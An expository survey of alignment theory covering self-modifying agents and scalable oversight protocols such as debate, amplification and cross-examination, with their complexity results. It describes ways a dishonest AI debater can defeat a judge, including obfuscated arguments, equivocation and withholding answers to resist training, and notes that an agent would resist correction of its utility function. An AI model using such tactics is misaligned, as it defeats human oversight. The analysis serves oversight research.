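Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy. By the agent's current utility function, installing a policy that would sometimes act worse than the original has a lower expected value than keeping the original. An optimal agent never chooses the option with the lower value, so any policy it installs will act optimally at the next step. The same reasoning then applies to the step after that.

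*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier, similar proposition about agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed this restriction, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

"Harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's original utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won, because this would change the information the agent receives, not its utility function.

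### How a small error can grow

The proof requires an agent that never chooses an even slightly worse option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent is imperfect in one of four ways: it chooses slightly suboptimal actions, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discounts the future too heavily.

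They measure the loss at step t as the value the agent fails to obtain from that step onwards. An agent can earn between 0 and 1 points per step, and each step of delay multiplies a point's value by the discount factor γ. The most it can earn is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 points for γ = 0.99. Their formulas then give the following limits.

| Imperfection | Example | Largest possible loss, out of 100 points |
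|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Each step's utility is off by up to 0.001. | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities are off by up to 0.001. | About 18 at every step |
| Wrong discount factor | The agent uses 0.9 when 0.99 is correct. | About 87 at every step |
| Suboptimal choices | The agent's initial choice is up to 0.001 points worse than the best. | 0.001 at first, about 23 after 1,000 steps and all 100 after 1,146 steps |

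Only suboptimal choices allow the loss to grow over time. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a wrong utility function or wrong beliefs, it installs only policies that are optimal by its own knowledge. Its successors make the same mistake but don't add to it. The loss can still be large from the start, as the example with the wrong discount factor shows. That agent would rather earn one point per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards than wait seven steps and then earn one point per step forever.

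For an agent that makes suboptimal choices, the limit is

loss at step t ≤ min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the largest error in its initial choice. The growth comes from discounting. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each day on which it cleans the house, and γ is 0.99. It could install a program that cleans for 1,146 days and then stops forever. From the day it stops, the robot loses the full 100 points. On the first day, however, those points are worth only 100 × 0.99¹¹⁴⁶, or slightly less than 0.001. A robot that tolerates errors of 0.001 could therefore install this program. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ = 0.9 and the same tolerance, the robot could stop cleaning after 88 days.

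Tětek and colleagues prove that this limit is accurate to within a factor of γ, using a chain of policies much like the robot's program. Each policy installs the next one, and the early policies act perfectly while the later ones choose the worst action. This is a worst case, and they don't predict that every imperfect agent will decline this way. Their agent can modify itself without restriction, and nobody can correct it. They also assume a fixed limit on the agent's errors instead of deriving it from the agent's available computation, as a theory of bounded optimality would.

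Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that can't modify itself as staying within ε of the best choice in every situation. If so, the robot could never stop cleaning, because it would lose 100 points on the day it stopped. But being within ε on the first day doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within ε later, since a fixed policy can also include an instruction to stop cleaning after 1,146 days. Self-modification is dangerous in their model because it lets the agent replace the procedure that would have kept its later choices close to the best.

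Whether the decline matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the discount factor reflects what the owner wants, the owner has lost less than 0.001 points in total by their own standard. Tětek and colleagues are more concerned about designers who care about the distant future but use discounting because planning that far ahead takes too much computation. Limited search would then contribute to the problem in two ways, by making the agent's choices suboptimal and by giving the designers a reason to discount.

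Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that know about their limitations, which might be more reluctant to rewrite themselves. In the present model this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could make the same kind of error when deciding whether to trust its judgement.

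## Oversight protocols judged at optimal play

A strong search can help the overseer. Some researchers design training games in which one AI system earns its reward by exposing another's mistakes, then ask what answers the game would produce under optimal play, where every participant uses its best possible strategy. Under optimal play, a judge with modest abilities can get correct answers to questions far too hard for it to check alone, but the participants may need an impossible amount of computation to play that well.

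### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. After training, users can take an answer without holding a debate.

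Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. This rule suits the debaters Irving and colleagues are interested in, who already know the best arguments, though it would be harsh for people who learn from each other as they talk. When debaters who know the best arguments choose one path through the tree of possible arguments, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

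Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. They also hope that training the two debaters against each other will bring both close to optimal play, which is a tractability assumption.

### A plan that survives every reply

For their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and they put no limit on the debaters' computation. A debate with two turns could settle whether the cleaning robot has a plan that scores at least 8, by the owner's true reward, whichever doors the family leaves shut. Alice names a plan x, Bob names the shut doors y, and H returns 1 if the robot would score at least 8 that afternoon. The answer is yes exactly when

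∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a plan x such that, for every reply y, H returns 1. If the family shuts at most one door, Alice can win with any nine-room plan, because it scores 9, or 8 if one of its doors is shut.

If the family may shut two doors, Alice has no winning plan. Bob beats a nine-room plan by shutting two of its doors, which leaves a score of 7. He beats the ten-room plan by leaving every door open, so the robot floods the house and scores −40. He beats an eight-room plan by shutting one of its doors, and shorter plans never reach 8. Bob therefore always wins under optimal play, and the judge correctly concludes that no suitable plan exists.

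A judge alone would have to consider 56 replies to each plan: no shut doors, ten single doors and 45 pairs. To check all 1,024 plans, the judge would have to score 57,344 combinations, while the judge of a debate scores only one. If the house had 100 rooms and the family could shut any number of doors, the judge of a debate would still score only one combination, but brute force would require scoring 2²⁰⁰. The debate moves this work to the debaters, because Alice can be sure of her plan only if she has ruled out every reply, and even Opt could not find her plan in one call.

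Irving and colleagues compare debate with other kinds of training by the class of problems each can solve. A judge who answers questions without help can solve problems in P. They compare this to supervised learning, where a system learns from worked examples. If a single system proposes answers for the judge to check, as in reinforcement learning, the two together can solve problems in NP. A two-turn debate can solve problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further turn adds a level.

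### How longer debates reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses a textbook result that every such problem can be written in the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ …", ending in a polynomial-time check. The debaters take turns choosing the x's, and the judge performs the check. Such debates cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work through the possible debates one branch at a time, using only enough memory for the current branch.

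Counting prime numbers shows how a long debate can end in an easy check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, so she claims four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second half, and Alice has to divide it again. Each time, her extra prime must be in one of the two halves, and Bob chooses that half. After four divisions she is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't.

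For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the judge would follow 200 halvings of the range, do some addition and test one number. Alice would need to start with the correct count, which takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps to find with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite. Bob would need similar counts to know which half to challenge. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

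Even polynomial work could be too much for a human judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the minimum number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. This number can be small because the debaters can also argue about the judge's own calculation. Suppose that calculation, H, consists of a million logical steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to locate the step and three more to check it, for a total of 23. The judge can rely on this check only if Bob would have found any mistake that Alice made.

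### Hubinger's classification

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extended this analysis to other training methods. He assumed that the human can solve every problem in P but nothing harder, that the training process and the models have unlimited computation, and that the human can query the models during training.

Hubinger then says that a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to verify the answers, but does have to know that the model is optimal. He notes that if the judge could accept only answers they could verify, debate would reach NP instead of PSPACE.

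Several of the proposals are versions of amplification, in which a model learns from a person who can ask the model for help. If the model imitates this person perfectly, its answers match those of someone whose helpers also have helpers, and so on without end. Alignment researchers call this imaginary hierarchy HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In weak HCH, people exchange ordinary text short enough to read, while in strong HCH their messages may also contain pointers to texts of any length.

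Hubinger's first list understated three of the proposals. He corrected it in July 2020, as Hubinger (2020) explains in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Proposal | What training rewards | First list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Answering as a human would | P | P |
| Debate | Winning the judge's verdict | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification, weak HCH | Answering as a human would with the model's help | PSPACE | EXP |
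| Approval-based amplification | Answers that a human rates highly with the model's help | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | High ratings from a second model, trained to match the judgements of a human with AI help | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | For one model, predicting the human's conclusion; for another, finding arguments that change the prediction | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | Winning the verdict, with the option of questioning earlier copies of the opponent | NEXP | NEXP |
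| Strong HCH, or market making with pointers | As for amplification or market making, with pointers to long texts | Every problem a computer can solve in finite time | Unchanged |

Hubinger's proofs establish lower bounds, so a higher class in the table may reflect a better proof, as it did in the three corrected rows, rather than a more powerful method.

### Amplification one step at a time

Hubinger's original proof for weak HCH uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of a computer. The machine has a state and a tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, may replace it, moves along the tape and may change its state. In the proof, the human reports the result if the machine has already stopped. Otherwise, the human carries out one step and asks the AI model to carry out the rest.

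Suppose the machine has to decide whether 1011 contains an odd number of ones. Its state records whether it has seen an even or odd number so far. The successive questions are

1. state "even", still to read 1011
2. state "odd", still to read 011
3. state "odd", still to read 11
4. state "even", still to read 1
5. state "odd", nothing left to read.

A human can answer "odd" to the fifth question without help. For the fourth, the human carries out one step, asks the model the fifth question and repeats its answer. A model that imitates the human perfectly must therefore answer "odd" to the fifth question, then to the fourth, and so on back to the first. The same argument works for any machine that eventually stops, however many steps it takes.

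Each question in this proof contains the whole tape, so the tape has to be short enough for a human to read, which limits the method to PSPACE. The corrected proof asks about one place on the tape at a time, such as the symbol three places to the left of the machine's head at step i. The human works out the answer by asking a few questions about step i − 1. These questions stay short even when the tape and the running time are exponentially long, since a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. A commenter on the first post had sketched a similar proof, and Hubinger credits Sam Eisenstat with help on part of the published one.

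Both proofs require perfect imitation, so a near-maximal score is not enough. Suppose the model wrongly answers "even" to each of the first five questions. Its first four answers match the human's, because the human repeats the model's answer to the next question. The model imitates the human correctly on four of the five questions but gets all five wrong. In a chain of 2¹⁰⁰ questions, one failure of imitation could make every earlier answer wrong, and a training run that sampled questions at random would almost certainly never find it.

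### Cross-examination

Debate is limited to PSPACE partly because the judge cannot read a very large object, such as the full state of a long computation. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a practical version of this problem that arose when people debated physics puzzles. One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air, and the debater switched between the two depending on which part of the argument was challenged.

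Barnes and colleagues therefore let each debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what came afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument. The questioner can ask several times and show the judge any answer that contradicts the opponent's present position.

This rule expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that three colours can fill a network of 2ⁿ points so that no neighbours share a colour. The colouring is too large for the judge to read. If Bob asks one copy of Alice about two neighbouring points, she can make up two different colours on the spot. If he asks two separate copies about one point each, they can be sure of giving different colours only if they agreed on a colouring in advance. If two neighbours share a colour in that colouring, Bob can ask about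 those two points.

To do so, Bob has to know which points to ask about. With n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ points, and a colouring might fail at only one pair. If a valid colouring exists, an honest Alice also has to find it. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows how the other would answer. This helps Bob learn what Alice knows, but it doesn't help if neither of them knows where the flaw is.

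### The objection from unreachable optima

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that such results don't support the safety of any system people could build, because they concern optimal strategies that no physical machine could follow. At their optimum, debate, amplification and the related methods would solve problems outside P, which physical machines can't do in practice. The commenter noted that this reasoning assumes that P doesn't contain PSPACE.

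Another commenter answered that computers can run exponential algorithms, and that P describes only which problems stay manageable as they grow. The critic replied that he had meant what machines can do in practice. That limits his objection to questions so large that the debaters can neither search all the possibilities nor find a shortcut. Two ordinary computers could play the ten-room debate perfectly, because they would have only 57,344 combinations to check.

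On those questions, suboptimal play can help the wrong side. Suppose the family may shut up to two doors, but Bob can try only one of the 56 replies, chosen at random. He refutes a nine-room plan with 36 of the 56 replies, or 64% of the time. He refutes the ten-room plan only if he leaves every door open, which happens less than 2% of the time. Alice therefore does best against him by proposing the ten-room plan, which can flood the house, and training would reward her for it. Bob would need about 39 random tries for an even chance of refuting it.

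Other replies to the critic questioned whether to take the complexity classes literally. In the original debate paper, P stands for whatever the human judge can do alone. On that reading, the first premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The critic took the classes literally because Hubinger's proofs have the human doing work that people don't normally do. Hubinger said he had assumed what the proofs needed, and that they could reasonably be read as something like analogies that indicate how powerful the proposals are in theory.

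The analogy addresses the complaint that the results assume impossible machines, but it can't guarantee that a real system is safe. Its value depends on whether real systems would succeed for reasons similar to those in the proofs. One participant found the debate proof more convincing than Hubinger's proofs for this reason. Real debaters might plausibly narrow a disagreement until a judge can settle it, but nobody expects amplification to work by simulating a Turing machine.

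Another commenter doubted that complexity classes correspond to real AI systems in any obvious way. A problem belongs to P if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows the algorithm. For example, if a general AI invented a fast method for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine, the problem would have been in P all along, even though people hadn't written the program. Under Hubinger's first assumption, the human therefore has every fast algorithm without having to discover it, which is more than limited computing power would suggest.

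When the critic asked whether he accepted the argument, Hubinger agreed that conclusions about optimal models don't necessarily carry over to real ones. He thought researchers therefore needed guarantees that hold away from the optimum, but he didn't see this as bad news for the proposals themselves.

Later researchers have made some of these missing guarantees explicit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* combines debate with a guarantee that training explores enough, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument is flawed, but neither can efficiently locate the flaw. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists protocols for players with less computation among its open problems. It also asks for protocols that prevent a debater from withholding its best answers to keep training from reinforcing them. This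 withholding could keep training from reaching optimal play even when the debater has enough computation to play optimally.

### Human judgement as a black box

Debate needs a strong opponent to catch lies. In an interactive proof, a concept from complexity theory, a single untrusted system can prove its answers without one. The proof is a conversation between a prover with unlimited computation and a judge who runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that these conversations can settle every problem in PSPACE. The prover may still need enormous computation to make its case, but the judge rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does.

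The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge can then evaluate these expressions at numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the two expressions are equal when y = 1. The first expression becomes x and the second becomes 1, so they agree only at x = 1. If the judge picks x at random from 101 numbers, the false claim passes with probability 1/101. In the full protocol, the prover makes claims about polynomials that summarise exponentially many cases, and the judge tests those claims at random numbers.

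Human judgement isn't a formula that anyone can evaluate at such numbers. The owner of the house can say how good an afternoon's work is if the robot cleans the kitchen (1) or skips it (0), but has no opinion if the value for the kitchen is 57. In *The need to relativise in debate* (June 2025), Irving argues that oversight results should therefore hold when human judgement is an oracle that everyone can query but nobody can inspect. A result relativises if it still holds when every participant has access to the same oracle.

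The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Relative to a random oracle, single-prover interactive proofs cannot decide every problem in PSPACE, with probability one. Debate's theorem does relativise, because its proof uses H only as a black box. Alice and Bob still choose their moves in turn, and H can consult the oracle during the final check. Similarly, two provers who cannot communicate can reach NEXP if the judge can turn the problem into polynomials, while competing debaters with cross-examination can reach it even with an oracle. Debate therefore works with judgements that nobody can write down as a formula, but the judge must depend on an opponent who can find the lie.

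A useful result must survive relativisation, but surviving it isn't evidence that a method will work. A shared oracle represents human judgement as a black box but doesn't limit the debaters' computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* criticises the original debate framework for assuming that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. The model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle and requires the honest debater's strategy to be efficient.

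A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover protocols that work with an oracle in two special cases. In one, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so the judge can still put in other numbers. In the other, the final answer doesn't change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Human judgement could fit the second case when a conclusion depends on the average of thousands of opinions, but not when it depends on one person's answer to one question.

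## Oversight protocols when the debaters have limited computation

Debate gives correct answers under optimal play because the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. A debater with limited computation may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the false step. This problem appeared in experiments with people in 2020, and theorists have since designed several protocols to address it.

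### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which colleagues and contractors debated physics puzzles in front of human judges recruited through an online service. The first judges often decided badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano screened later recruits. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the puzzles hard.

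Barnes and Christiano tested the rules of debate in experiments and changed them when dishonest debaters could exploit them. To stop evasive answers, they made each side state definite claims and limited the next round to one objection. To stop debaters from returning to the same question forever, they deducted part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Because human debaters can't be copied for cross-examination, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

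Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest debater scores better on average.

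An obfuscated argument contains a few false steps among a great many true ones. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics puzzle they were studying, and no change to the debate rules solved the problem.

This method is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false, and if A is false, so is the first. The debater can split each part again in the same way with a new statement. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, only one of them false, and twenty rounds produce more than a million. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know which statement is false.

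A judge who could recognise such arguments could throw them out, but honest arguments look much the same. The honest debaters' arguments already had about 30 steps when less than half written out, and an error in any of many steps could ruin the conclusion. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them are right.

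A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. But an expert may suspect obfuscation because they have solved many physics problems and sense that a certain approach gets messy. They may be right without having an argument that a layperson could check.

The experiments show that people can build such arguments, but they don't show how often AI systems would do so. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

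### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a hypothetical debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

The honest debater reports the test result and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor could find that factor by repeatedly halving the range. The factor lies below the square root of RSA-2048, so there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, and 1,024 halvings would leave one.

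The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to tell which. If the judge picks a step at random from either argument, it will almost certainly be correct. To tell the arguments apart, the judge has to check enough steps that a flaw would probably show up. If there are enough resources for that, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments and let a model trained to imitate a human check every step.

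Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error is good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the claims about factors. Barnes and Christiano could not find a similar way to expose the obfuscated physics arguments.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could establish a conclusion by exploring a few branches of an argument far too large to write out. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, meaning those whose supporting argument is short enough to write out and check. They think this limit matters because experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. An AI system that has learned from a vast number of examples may also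 have justified confidence in things it couldn't prove this way.

### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* considers only arguments that a debater can write out in full, and reduces the human work of checking them. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of her work and predicts what a person would say wherever a step depends on human judgement. The other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it by asking a person at most one question.

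If solving a problem takes T steps, each honest debater needs computation proportional to T log T. A dishonest opponent loses even with unlimited computation, because correct work contains no false step to point to, and an honest debater can find a false step in incorrect work by redoing it. The number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows.

This version assumes that every human question has one fixed answer. When people disagree, Alice instead predicts how likely a person is to say yes. For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps university students learn. Alice gathers the studies and leaves one out, predicting that a person would find a clear flaw in its method with probability 3/4. If Bob objects to this prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw.

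Small errors in many predictions could add up, so the guarantee requires a limit, K, on their combined effect. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K times that amount. The number of questions people must answer grows with K², so the protocol saves human work only if K is well below √T, where T is the number of steps in the argument. For a million steps, K must be well below 1,000. Even if the number of questions doesn't grow with T, it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, a single objection would require roughly 20 million human answers, far too many for a practical system.

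Alice must also be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. An AI system might solve a problem quickly with rules of thumb it learned in training, while an argument that people could follow might be as long as all the system's training data.

Alice and Bob can shorten a debate by expanding only the part of the argument Bob disputes. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but if Alice explains only the step Bob challenges, she writes only 2,000 steps. This works if Bob knows which step to challenge, but Alice can split an easy question into 1,000 hard ones, such as questions about the factors of RSA-2048, and then Bob has to check them all.

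The same post considers letting Bob set traps. He could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the result has a factor in a certain range. If she says no, he can produce the factor and prove that she claims knowledge she doesn't have. But Bob can't set such traps for every kind of problem. He can easily choose a file, compute its fingerprint with a hash function and ask for a matching file, but if the fingerprint has to begin with a long run of zeros, he can't find a suitable file any faster than Alice can. A commenter also pointed out that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the trap. The reply conceded that nobody had a useful way to formalise when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against her.

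### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the definition of stability.

Alice first answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps.

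1. Alice says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
3. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's last estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
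4. Alice chooses a sub-claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 points in the tenth, for an average of zero. She can expect to gain points only if she knows more than Bob about which sub-claim is false.

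Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy of limited size that assigns probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth on average. This limits the reward she can get by lying, even if her sub-claims are too hard for either debater to judge.

For an honest Alice to still be able to win, her argument must be stable. Suppose each sub-claim separately has a probability of at most ε of being answered incorrectly. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated, the probability that its conclusion differs from the one implied by the correct answers is at most ρε. This definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability, correcting a faulty version that used its probability given the answers to others.

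Without stability, Bob could lie about the main claim and divide the error among so many sub-claims that Alice could never catch him in a large one. If an argument is ρ-stable with ρ = 4, an error of 1 in the main claim means an error of at least 1/4 in some sub-claim, at least 1/16 at the next level, and at least 1/1,024 after five levels. The protocol multiplies the points at stake by ρ in each round, so an honest Alice who follows the largest error can recover the points she lost earlier.

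If Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is stable, she can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096 of a point. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The term η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. If he makes it small enough, an Alice who is right 90% of the time earns less than one who is always right. The protocol needs stability only so that an honest Alice can win. If she has no stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects her argument, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept a false answer.

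Bob's guarantee is average-case over the distribution of questions, so Alice can still do well on some of them by lying. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

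The theorem limits the size of Bob's strategy but not the computation needed to find it. The proof builds the strategy by gradient descent, improving his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody can run that procedure, because every step requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. We therefore still have to assume that ordinary training would find a good Bob, although this is a much weaker assumption than that he can find every flaw.

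The requirements on Alice are also strict. To guarantee that she answers more than 95% of questions correctly in the five-level example, the theorem requires her to know the answers to all her sub-claims on all but about 2.4 questions in a million, and to have stable arguments equally often. The limit on the size of Bob's strategy contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, because he must give a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is about a billion with ten sub-claims and about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ with 99.

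### Rejecting sensitive arguments

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who helped design the protocol, found and fixed the error in the theorem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that they later designed with Jonah Brown-Cohen. In this protocol, Alice says whether each of her sub-claims is true or false. Bob may reject her argument if it is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a person can judge the answer.

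Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the main claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of picking one she is wrong about.

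Checking one paper may require another debate with 99 sub-claims. If Alice's answer about a paper is false, Bob again has about a 1/4 chance of choosing a false sub-claim. After five levels, he has about a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of reaching a statement that a person can recognise as false. The complete argument has about 9.5 billion (99⁵) statements at the bottom level, but about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching the lie at least once.

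If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers pass, a single false answer changes the result. Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1/50 at each level, and to 1 in 312.5 million over five levels. To prevent this, the protocol sets a limit on sensitivity, and Alice loses at once if she exceeds it.

| Papers that Alice says pass | False answers needed to overturn the majority | Chance of picking one | Average number of five-level debates needed to catch the lie |
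|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 30 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 200 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 880 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 65,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 312.5 million |

The last column assumes that Alice tells as few lies as possible at every level. With a limit of 4, 66 is the smallest number she can claim, because 65 papers would give a sensitivity of 65/16, slightly more than 4. She loses with any smaller majority, even if her claim is true.

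For other ways of combining sub-claims, Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a nonnegative weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight across all sub-claims is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight.

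In the example with 66 papers, each paper gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. An argument that needs all of its q sub-claims to be true has a sensitivity of q, so picking at random is no better than searching all of them.

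Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote because all the papers Alice supports are interchangeable. An arbitrary rule can have nearly 2^q sensitive blocks, so the number of sub-claims at each level may still have to be small.

This protocol has a worst-case guarantee that holds for every question. An honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument within the limit and answer all its sub-claims. If she answers the main question incorrectly, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Bob follows a fixed procedure, so his success doesn't depend on training him to respond to Alice.

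However, lying can reduce the chance of winning a single debate only very slightly. In a five-level debate with a limit of 4, a lying Alice may still win 99.9% of the time. The model also assumes that human judgement gives one fixed answer to each question. If people gave a different answer one time in a hundred, an honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a lying one might lose only 1.1%. Telling the two apart would then take far more than 4,700 debates.

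### A limit for every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They consider an argument with d levels, a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step and a different human question at the end of each branch. To combine the strengths of Bob and the judge, they treat the two as a single checker that can see the whole argument and talk to Alice. If this checker is to be wrong with probability at most δ, the number of human answers m that it looks up must satisfy

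m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ.

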